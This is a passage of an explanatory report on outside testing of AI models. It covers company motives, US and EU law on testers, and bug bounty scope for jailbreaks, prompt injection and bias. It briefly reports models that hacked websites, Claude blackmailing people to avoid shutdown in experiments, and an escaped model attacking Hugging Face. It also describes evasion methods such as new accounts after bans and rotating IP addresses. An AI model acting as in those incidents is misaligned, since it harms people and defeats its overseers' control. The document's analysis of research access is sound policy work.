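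Companies' own documents offer some support for this explanation on copyright, such as Midjourney's threat to collect money from users and Meta's license clause on intellectual-property lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The case shows that a company may come to regard tests of its model as evidence against it, though it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a neutral academic, since the newspaper was its opponent in court.

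Companies gained another reason for caution in October 2026, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it sought marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before under consumer protection laws. Such a request could easily cover an internal message about an outsider's report. But neither article links the subpoenas to restrictions on outside research, many of which predate the subpoenas by years.

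The subpoenas also show why refusing reports may not protect a company. They followed several incidents in which the companies' models had hacked into websites, and turning away outside investigators would not have prevented those incidents or the news coverage. Someone whose report a company refuses can also publish it, which makes the record public. The most damaging record is probably of a report that the company received and ignored. If the company had fixed the problem in April, it could cite the investigator's email in its defense.

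The Fable 5 case is more worrying for companies because an outsider's finding led to the loss of a product within days. Anthropic had only 90 minutes to remove the model, according to a source familiar with its position. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said the findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Security specialists feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. A developer could also decide to let fewer outsiders look for jailbreaks, though Axios reports no company doing so.

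### Avoiding bad publicity

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that few companies let outside experts test their systems "for fear of exposing flaws in their products." Longpre and colleagues had already suggested that limiting access helps companies avoid damaging headlines. Largely the same researchers wrote both, so the two judgments are not independent, and the restrictions affect these researchers themselves. Companies don't give this reason, but we would expect them not to whether or not it is true.

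The best evidence is still indirect. Midjourney suspended Reid Southen more than once after an embarrassing investigation, but it may have been more worried about copyright claims than its reputation. Anthropic's quick reversal over Fable 5's hidden safeguard shows that a company can be sensitive to criticism, but in that case publicity made it more open.

Publicity about flaws doesn't always hurt a company. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, points out that Anthropic has published alarming facts about its own models, including experiments in which Claude tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Jones thinks these disclosures have improved the company's reputation for transparency. But Jones also cites research finding that scandals damage a company's image and make consumers less likely to buy from it. Other academics found that the effect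 of voluntary disclosure depends on the company's existing reputation and how it presents the news.

Even if Jones is right, a company that announces its own problem chooses when to announce it, how to word it and what remedy to present with it. It loses that control when an outsider publishes first, so Anthropic's good experience with self-disclosure is weak evidence that outside findings would not harm it.

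Critics often compare AI companies with social media platforms, which had a similar conflict with researchers. According to Longpre and colleagues, platforms used their terms of service to control access even to public posts and to limit negative exposure. Researchers reported account suspensions, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of being sued, which prevented some research.

The outcome was partial access for approved researchers, as in Meta's arrangement with the University of Michigan. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give certain data to researchers whom regulators have vetted. In the United States, a safe harbor for social media research was still only a proposal in Congress when Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024, and they thought it would probably not cover the main generative AI services. A similar outcome for AI would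 help a university laboratory far more than an independent artist like Southen.

### Saving time in a race

An outside report takes up the time of people who could be working on the next model. An engineer may need days to reproduce a subtle behavioral flaw, and a company that spends those days could fall behind rivals that don't.

Companies acknowledge the pressure to move quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes safety and speed as sometimes in tension and calls for industry-wide measures to prevent a race to the bottom. The company explained Fable 5's hidden safeguard partly by saying that it had allowed a quick release with very few false alarms. Researcher access programs were also thinly staffed in 2024, which fits the same pressure.

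None of this evidence shows that a company turned investigators away because a competitor was close behind. Limited staff would have the same effect in a company with no rivals. Of the six reasons, competitive pressure is the most plausible as a background influence, but it is also the hardest to connect to any particular decision.

Advocates of outside investigation usually reply that outsiders save a company more work than they create. Klyman and colleagues argue that small corporate safety teams can't examine every risk of a general-purpose model, while thousands of university researchers could. Letting universities vet the applicants would save the company more time. Outsiders can do much of the searching, but company staff still have to read the findings, decide whether they are right and do nearly all of the repair.

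### Why a worthwhile test can lose a company money

A company could resist a test that is plainly good for the public without being careless or malicious. In an example with invented numbers, a company has to decide whether to allow and pay for an outside test that costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a real flaw. Learning about the flaw would be worth $50,000 to the company, but the publicity would cost it $100,000. Fixing the flaw would spare users $500,000 of harm.

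A valid finding therefore leaves the company $50,000 worse off. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $5,000, and the $2,000 cost of the test brings the total to $7,000. The test also spares users an expected $50,000 of harm, which is 25 times its cost. After subtracting the company's loss, the expected net benefit to everyone is $43,000. But the company makes the decision, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

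Several changes could affect that decision:

| Arrangement | The company's calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10% × ($50,000 − $100,000) − $2,000 | −$7,000 |
| Private notice reduces the publicity cost to $20,000 | 10% × ($50,000 − $20,000) − $2,000 | +$1,000 |
| The company is liable for a fifth of the harm to users | 10% × ($50,000 − $100,000 + $100,000) − $2,000 | +$3,000 |
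| The company pays $25,000 for a valid report and nothing for the test | 10% × ($50,000 − $100,000 − $25,000) | −$7,500 |
| The company pays $25,000 and gets private notice | 10% × ($50,000 − $20,000 − $25,000) | +$500 |

*Private notice* works because the company can announce the flaw and the fix together, which makes the story milder. With these numbers, private notice changes the company's decision only if it brings the publicity cost below $30,000.

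*Liability* makes the company pay for some of the harm that would otherwise fall on users. The test becomes worthwhile once the company expects to bear more than 14% of that harm. This assumes the company is liable whether or not it knew about the flaw. If it is liable only for flaws it knew about, liability can discourage testing. Suppose the fix is incomplete, another $100,000 of harm occurs anyway, and the company has to pay for it because of the report. Its expected loss from the test then rises from $7,000 to $17,000.

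*Paid reports* don't change the company's decision by themselves. The investigator now pays for the test, so a 10% chance of earning a reward is worthwhile only if the reward is more than $20,000. A $25,000 bounty therefore persuades the investigator to do the work, but it leaves the company slightly worse off than before. The company benefits only if the investigator agrees to private notice in return. Klyman and colleagues proposed that the US Defense Department extend its planned bounties to unsafe behavior in the AI models it uses. If the government paid for everything in this example, the company would still expect to lose $5,000 through publicity.

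The numbers also hold only if the flaw stays hidden when the company refuses the test. That is optimistic, since the firm that jailbroke Grok took the results to a news outlet. If there is an even chance that someone else would find the flaw and publish it without warning, refusing has an expected cost of $2,500. That is still better for the company than the original loss of $7,000, but $3,500 worse than allowing the test with private notice.

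## Does the law protect outside investigators or oblige companies to answer them?

A company that objects to an outside test can close the investigator's account and, in principle, sue. American law gives good-faith testers of AI models patchy protection against lawsuits and almost none against losing an account. Companies also have few duties toward testers. American and European rules on AI incidents mostly require companies to report a problem to the government, and seldom require them to answer the outsider who found it.

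### Two American laws that worry testers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main American anti-hacking law. Among other things, it forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. A violation can be a crime, and the computer's owner can usually sue if the violation cost them at least $5,000.

It is often unclear whether someone who breaks a website's rules still has authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA by searching a license-plate database in return for money. He had a right to use the database, though not for that purpose.

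The investigator with the résumés is in a similar position. The model answers anyone with an account, so asking it something the company's terms forbid is probably a breach of contract rather than hacking. An investigator who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker case, because the company has withdrawn its permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

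Investigators who use an AI agent to run tests are still responsible for them. In August 2026 the same appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act on a website for its user. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research from disclose.io, reports that the court treated the agent as a tool and the user as the person accessing the site. The court left Amazon free to argue that Perplexity had broken a contract.

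The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research also tells prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service. This makes a prosecution over the résumé test very unlikely. But the department can change the policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

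The second law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998. It forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking mainly of piracy, such as cracking the encryption on a film disc, but software is copyrighted too, so the law can apply to someone who breaks into a program to look for flaws. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted 1,000 jailbreak prompts as 1,000 acts, the investigator could owe $200,000 even at the lowest rate.

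### OpenAI's hacking accusation

OpenAI has accused one outside tester of hacking. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 and gave examples of its models repeating the newspaper's articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use.

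OpenAI made the accusation to defend itself and did not seek damages for hacking. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, called the accusation vague and not clearly linked to section 1201. In April 2025 the judge let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead, without holding that its testing was hacking. The wider litigation was still under way in November 2026, when outsiders filed briefs on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works (Schliep, 2026, *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case*). The accusation shows that a company may call unwelcome testing "hacking," but it is weak evidence that a court would agree.

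### The request for an exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, then Perlmutter. Applicants have to show that the ban on circumvention hinders lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will in the next three years. Good-faith security research already had an exemption, but it was doubtful whether testing a model for racial discrimination counted as security research.

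In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let people get around access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases." Weiss didn't propose wording for the rule or take part in the hearings. Most of the argument came from HackerOne, the company OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection of security research), and a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman.

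These supporters wanted the exemption to cover research on bias and on models that produce sexual images, infringe copyright or give other harmful answers. According to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council and the academics told the Office in August 2024 that the exemption should cover "trustworthiness" research, not only security or safety research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Warner called it essential to public safety and equity, according to Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*.

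The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. No AI company filed an objection of its own. The disc organizations pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players, so an exemption for AI research might let people crack the discs' copy protection. Joint Creators II had a stronger objection. Its lawyer said that whatever the Office decided about section 1201, it couldn't protect researchers from liability for breaking a company's terms of service.

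### Why the Copyright Office refused

Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed all of her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). She agreed that the research was important and that the testers probably weren't infringing anyone's copyright. But she concluded that section 1201 wasn't the obstacle, because the companies controlled the services and could shut the testers out with or without an exemption.

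She considered three ways researchers get around companies' restrictions. The first is opening a new account after a ban. A login system is a typical access control, and breaking through one could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who signs up again gets a valid password and uses it normally. Most district courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even if the user lacks permission.

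A program can deal with rate limits, the next restriction, by waiting longer each time the service rejects a request, a technique called backoff. Perlmutter thought this was closer to obeying the limit than to circumventing it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. Researchers can also send requests from a series of different internet addresses. A court had already rejected a similar claim about a website that blocked traffic from certain providers, because visitors could still reach the site through other providers and so the block did not effectively control access.

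The last technique was jailbreaking. Under section 1201, an access control has to require something like a password or a decryption key to let someone in. An AI model's safeguards require nothing like this, and an almost infinite variety of ordinary prompts will pass through them. One study that the supporters cited found that OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. Perlmutter added that a jailbreak prompt doesn't appear to disable anything, since the system processes it like any other prompt.

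The supporters also lacked evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. One team had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. This showed that suspensions hinder research, but the team didn't say it had feared the law. Reid Southen had opened two more accounts after Midjourney's bans and finished his project, and Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She also quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

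Her standard of proof was hard to meet, because a project that researchers never start leaves little evidence. She wanted at least one concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred, though not proof of a threatened lawsuit, and the supporters offered none. She thought general statements about a "chilling effect" were not enough, given how unlikely a successful claim seemed.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Many AI services give the model a "system prompt," instructions that users aren't meant to see. NTIA thought that tricking a model into revealing these instructions would be circumvention. It has a point, since the investigator would gain access to existing text that the company had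 tried to hide, which is different from persuading a model to write something new, such as a recipe for poison.

NTIA also suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some research on biased answers. Perlmutter declined, partly because that exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner. Someone who tests a model over the internet usually has neither. She had serious reservations about dropping this condition because that would let people circumvent controls on other people's servers and could leave the owners with substantial computing bills.

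### How the refusal helped researchers

The refusal had an upside for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, called the reasoning good news because it suggests that common testing methods don't violate section 1201. If a company threatened to sue the résumé investigator under section 1201 for using a jailbreak or opening a second account, the investigator's lawyer could cite the government's analysis. The council had asked for this clarification and had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but its account matches what Perlmutter wrote. She also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

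However, a Copyright Office opinion protects investigators less than an exemption would. Courts don't have to follow it, and Perlmutter based several of her conclusions on what she called a thin record. The center warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The opinion also doesn't affect other laws. A banned investigator who opens a new account probably doesn't violate section 1201, but the company could still sue for breach of contract or try a claim under the CFAA.

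Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the next round. In April 2026 the software-hosting company GitHub invited developers to suggest priorities for that round, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The source doesn't list the ten classes, so it doesn't show whether any of them covers AI research.

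The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed. *Policy Pulse* counted four petitions to renew it, and the Register intends to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. A request for a new exemption for AI research would need the concrete examples that were missing in 2024. Such examples may now be harder to find, because the Office's opinion gave researchers less reason to fear section 1201.

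### Safe harbors that companies can offer

Companies could remove much of the legal risk themselves, because both laws depend on permission. The CFAA forbids access without authorization, and section 1201 defines circumvention as getting past a control without the copyright owner's authority. A company that authorizes good-faith research in advance would find it hard to sue over that research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbor in 2024. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed standard disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. The *technical safe harbor* would protect the researcher's account. As one way to provide it, universities could vet researchers. For researchers without a university behind them, the company could offer a transparent appeals process in which it explained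 each suspension and allowed an independent review.

An investigator needs both the legal promise and a protected account. The legal promise alone would still let the company close the résumé investigator's account after the first hundred runs. If the account were protected but the company had made no legal promise, the investigator could finish the study and then face a lawsuit for publishing it.

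In January, HackerOne (2026) turned part of this idea into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action against the researchers. It also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, which could matter a lot where those terms forbid jailbreaking. If someone else brings a claim against a researcher over authorized work, the company promises to support the researcher.

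The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a recruitment firm builds its résumé scorer on another company's model and adopts the safe harbor. An investigator's prompts reach the other company's model, but that company has made no promise to the investigator. In 2024, HackerOne had told the Copyright Office about the reverse problem, in which a model's owner may welcome testing while businesses that run the model on their own platforms do not.

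It is unclear how widely companies have adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and Uber among the company's customers but doesn't name any that have adopted the framework. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop, so an investigator should look for it before starting a test.

### What European rules require of companies

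The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. As *Policy Pulse* explains, the reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team. The manufacturer doesn't have to send anything to the person who found the flaw.

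The act's remaining requirements take effect in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, and adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy. The consultant with the billing bug would have a legally required place to send the report, but the act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't protect testers from lawsuits.

It would help the résumé investigator even less. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a difference in average scores doesn't fit that definition. The act is also mainly about products, so it may not cover services that people use only through a website.

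The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more useful to people who test models. It is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, companies that accept the safety chapter agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. These commitments cover both protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

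In return, evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That limit is much better for an evaluator than a non-disclosure agreement with no end date.

The code still leaves out many outside investigators. Evaluators have to apply, and the company assesses them against published criteria. The commitment also concerns systemic risks, which are very large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A team looking for those dangers has a good claim to access, but someone who wants to compare how a model treats men's and women's résumés probably doesn't.

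The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has important gaps, and that incidents like the escaped OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty broadly. Even then, a company would only have to inform the regulator, so an investigator who had warned the company about the problem might still hear nothing.

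### What American rules require of companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state must also provide a way for members of the public to report these incidents, so an outsider can do so without going through the company. However, the incident must be extremely serious, so a biased résumé scorer would not qualify.

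The same law requires large developers to give staff who work on safety an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers inside the company, and to send anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. An outside investigator who found the same danger would have no right to a reply.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Illinois requires safety audits of the most advanced AI, as *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026. Audits bring in some outside scrutiny, but requiring them is different from requiring companies to read unsolicited reports.

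CISA's directive already requires federal agencies to publish disclosure policies. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill that would extend part of this duty to contractors. Regulators would change the purchasing rules so that many contractors could receive reports of possible vulnerabilities in the federal systems they run. As *Policy Pulse* points out, the Senate's bill had no such clause, and a nearly identical proposal had failed before. The clause also covers only receiving reports of security problems, so a contractor could receive one and never reply.

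### Laws that would protect testers directly

Some governments are considering laws that would protect investigators even if a company objected. In Britain, one proposed legal defense for security researchers would have covered only about 300 of an estimated 69,600 people, according to *Policy Pulse*. A later amendment in the House of Lords would have required the government only to report on whether such a defense is needed.

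Latvia published a more ambitious draft in July 2026. It would let researchers look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential services and other important organizations without first getting permission. An organization that received a report would have to notify the national cybersecurity authority and fix the problem. According to the draft's notes, organizations couldn't use restrictive program terms to narrow these rights. The duties to notify and fix are much stronger than any the AI laws impose, but they cover security vulnerabilities and wouldn't help someone who found bias.

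The draft's protection for researchers is less reliable than its duty to fix flaws. *Policy Pulse* criticizes it for judging researchers by what happens to the system rather than by what they intended. Researchers may not overload the system or endanger its data, and they must stop if in doubt. A careful researcher could lose protection by sending one harmless-looking request that crashes a fragile server.

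## Which reports do AI companies accept, and where does bias fall?

The law seldom requires a company to answer outsiders, so what happens to most reports depends on the company's own disclosure policy. Companies whose policies discuss AI usually accept reports of exposed data and unauthorized actions. They differ on whether to accept reports of prompt injection and harmful answers, most reject reports of jailbreaks, and very few mention bias in their policies.

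### Reporting channels at 264 companies

The broadest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model developers, coding assistants and data platforms. They left out AI consultants and companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

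The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of those they examined. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% offered little more than a contact address. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but an investigator trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 units. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One researcher then sorted the rest.

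Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive because these companies explain how to report AI flaws and which ones they want. They called another 115 silent because these companies accept reports but have not updated their policies to address AI. They called the last 103 restrictive, a harsh label for most of them, since 96 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the travel site Tripadvisor, excluded its AI product in December 2018, the earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any policy.

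Even a proactive company may refuse many AI reports. The nine most welcoming companies include Google, which doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and Anthropic, which pays for only a few. OpenAI was one of eight companies that sent AI complaints to a separate channel with no reward. A company whose policy is silent on AI may still be willing to fix an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code through the assistant.

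Policies that mention AI tend to offer testers more. Some form of safe harbor appears in 67% of them, compared with 18% of other policies, and 65% state a response time, compared with 31%. Companies with large security teams probably write fuller policies on every subject, including AI, so mentioning AI may not itself lead a company to treat testers better. The researchers studied the policies but not how companies handled actual reports, so they can't show how often companies kept to their stated response times.

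### Which flaws qualify

The 48 policies contain 140 statements that a particular kind of AI flaw is in or out of scope. These are the counts for some of the main kinds:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
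| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 companies state in their policies whether they accept jailbreak reports, so if one of them changed its position, the acceptance rate would move by nine percentage points. For hallucinations, it would move by 14 points. The other 253 companies don't say whether they accept jailbreak reports, but some might accept a serious one under their general rules.

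Overall, companies appear to accept a flaw most readily when the policy describes it by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data. Software security has always defined vulnerabilities this way. Companies also readily accept reports that someone can copy their model, because their own property is at risk.

Companies with public bug bounty prices for AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for conventional vulnerabilities. Of 33 such bounties, 20 used the same prices for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

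The researchers' full table has no row for bias. The closest category is harmful or insecure output, which the travel company Priceline defined as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses." Ten companies accept reports in this category, but they may not all accept reports of bias, since some may have dangerous instructions in mind.

### What has changed since August 2025

Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their programs since then. Google now has a single set of rules for AI flaws, and OpenAI accepts more reports about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. But all three companies still exclude most complaints about a model's answers from their public bounties.

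Google opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report unsafe content through each product's feedback function instead of the bounty.

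It can be hard to tell which reports qualify. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and excludes only content violations. Google seems to accept reports of attacks that harm somebody else's account or data. An injection that makes an assistant forward a user's bank statements should therefore qualify, but one that makes it insult the user probably would not.

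OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. It accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." Bias is not on the list, and a bias report would have trouble meeting the requirement for discrete remediation steps. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found only six rewarded findings and a recent average payment of $250, the program's minimum. The essay considers it most likely that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, though a lack of testers or strict judging would produce the same figures.

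OpenAI has been more generous with reports of conventional security flaws. In November 2026 it raised its rewards for security vulnerabilities to as much as $172,000 with bonuses (Help Net Security, 2026). A year earlier, it had begun assigning CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for vulnerabilities, to flaws in its own products, but it excluded "behavior or content" (OpenAI, 2025). An investigator who finds bias in ChatGPT therefore gets neither a reward nor a CVE number.

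Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure program in May and directed reporters to its paid bounty. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which reporters can send to a separate email address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days, but it is unclear whether this includes reports sent to that address. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for certain jailbreaks related to biological threats through another program, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

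Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty for security holes provided for public disclosure and for coordination with other organizations, but its form for reporting content, such as a harmful answer, provided for neither.

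### Do the reasons for exclusion hold up?

Among the companies that explained their exclusions, eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said a direct fix was impossible. Google and OpenAI have explained their exclusions more fully than most, so their arguments are the best to test.

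In 2024 Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. The first was that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. This is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but a poor one to ignore the poison recipe disguised as a scene in a novel, because the recipe can be used to harm someone other than the user.

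A better version of the argument is that some harmful answers add nothing to what a person could already find. Google (2023) excluded reports of answers to harmful questions when the same information was available online, and OpenAI has a similar rule for jailbreaks. That seems reasonable for a recipe in a library book, but the argument doesn't apply to bias. If a model marks down a job applicant for having a woman's name, it causes a harm that a search engine would not have caused. The applicant also isn't in the session, since the employer is using the model.

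The second reason was duplication. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but two jailbreak prompts might differ by only a few words and exploit the same weakness, so the company would have to decide whether to count them as one flaw or two. Bias reports raise the same question. If one investigator finds that a model underrates women who apply for engineering jobs and another finds the same for accounting, it isn't obvious whether the second has found anything new. This complicates deciding whom to pay, but a company could still read both reports, or judge all the entries together in a contest.

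Google's last reason was that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI argued more broadly on its bounty page that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." OpenAI introduced its exclusions with a warning in capital letters not to skim them, which suggests that people kept sending excluded reports anyway.

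This is largely true. Suppose the résumé investigator shows that a model rates women lower for engineering jobs. The developer can train the model on more examples, but that might leave the gap in accounting untouched or create a different one in nursing, so someone would have to test the whole model again. That is a research project, which doesn't suit a program that pays for quick repairs. OpenAI made the same distinction for its newer program, saying that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements," according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

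However, the argument also applies to flaws that companies do accept. Ten of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, even though attackers can phrase a hidden instruction in endless ways, so blocking one doesn't stop the next. Reports can also be useful when there is no quick fix. Google wants content complaints to go through its feedback function because it records details such as the model version, which staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training." OpenAI likewise says that its researchers use reports from its form to improve the model. The companies have given a reason to handle and pay for these reports differently, but not a reason to offer less acknowledgment or credit for them.

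Some biases can also be remedied without changing the model. A recruitment firm could remove names from résumés before giving them to the model, which takes an ordinary programmer about a day. This is a discrete step, though it wouldn't remove every clue to an applicant's sex, since a résumé may mention a women's football team. Or the firm could stop using the model to score people. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) mentions that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that was biased against women.

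Google also had trouble reproducing reports. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and closely related versions of it can respond differently. When staff don't see the reported problem, they can't tell, sometimes even with a clear video, whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the problem appears once in a hundred attempts.

The program worked despite this difficulty. In its first year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led to a fix or other mitigation, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty program. But Google had excluded jailbreaks from the start, so these figures don't show how well the program would have handled them.

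OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls this far too strict, because a single success can cause serious damage. The objection is strongest for attacks that are easy to repeat. If an injection works one time in ten and the attacker emails it to a million people whose assistants read their mail, it hijacks about 100,000 assistants. But a company that accepted every one-off failure would have to investigate many accidents. A threshold that depended on the severity of the harm would probably make more sense than a fixed one.

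### Where bias reports go

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Problems with content made up 41% of these incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of the 264 companies accept reports about such problems.

The contrast is striking, but both figures have limits. The 41% covers much more than bias. The database also depends heavily on news coverage, so it includes many cases of chatbots saying something outrageous and few security holes that a company quietly fixed. The 5% counts a tiny startup the same as Google. The gap would matter much less if the few companies that accept these reports made the products that cause most of the incidents.

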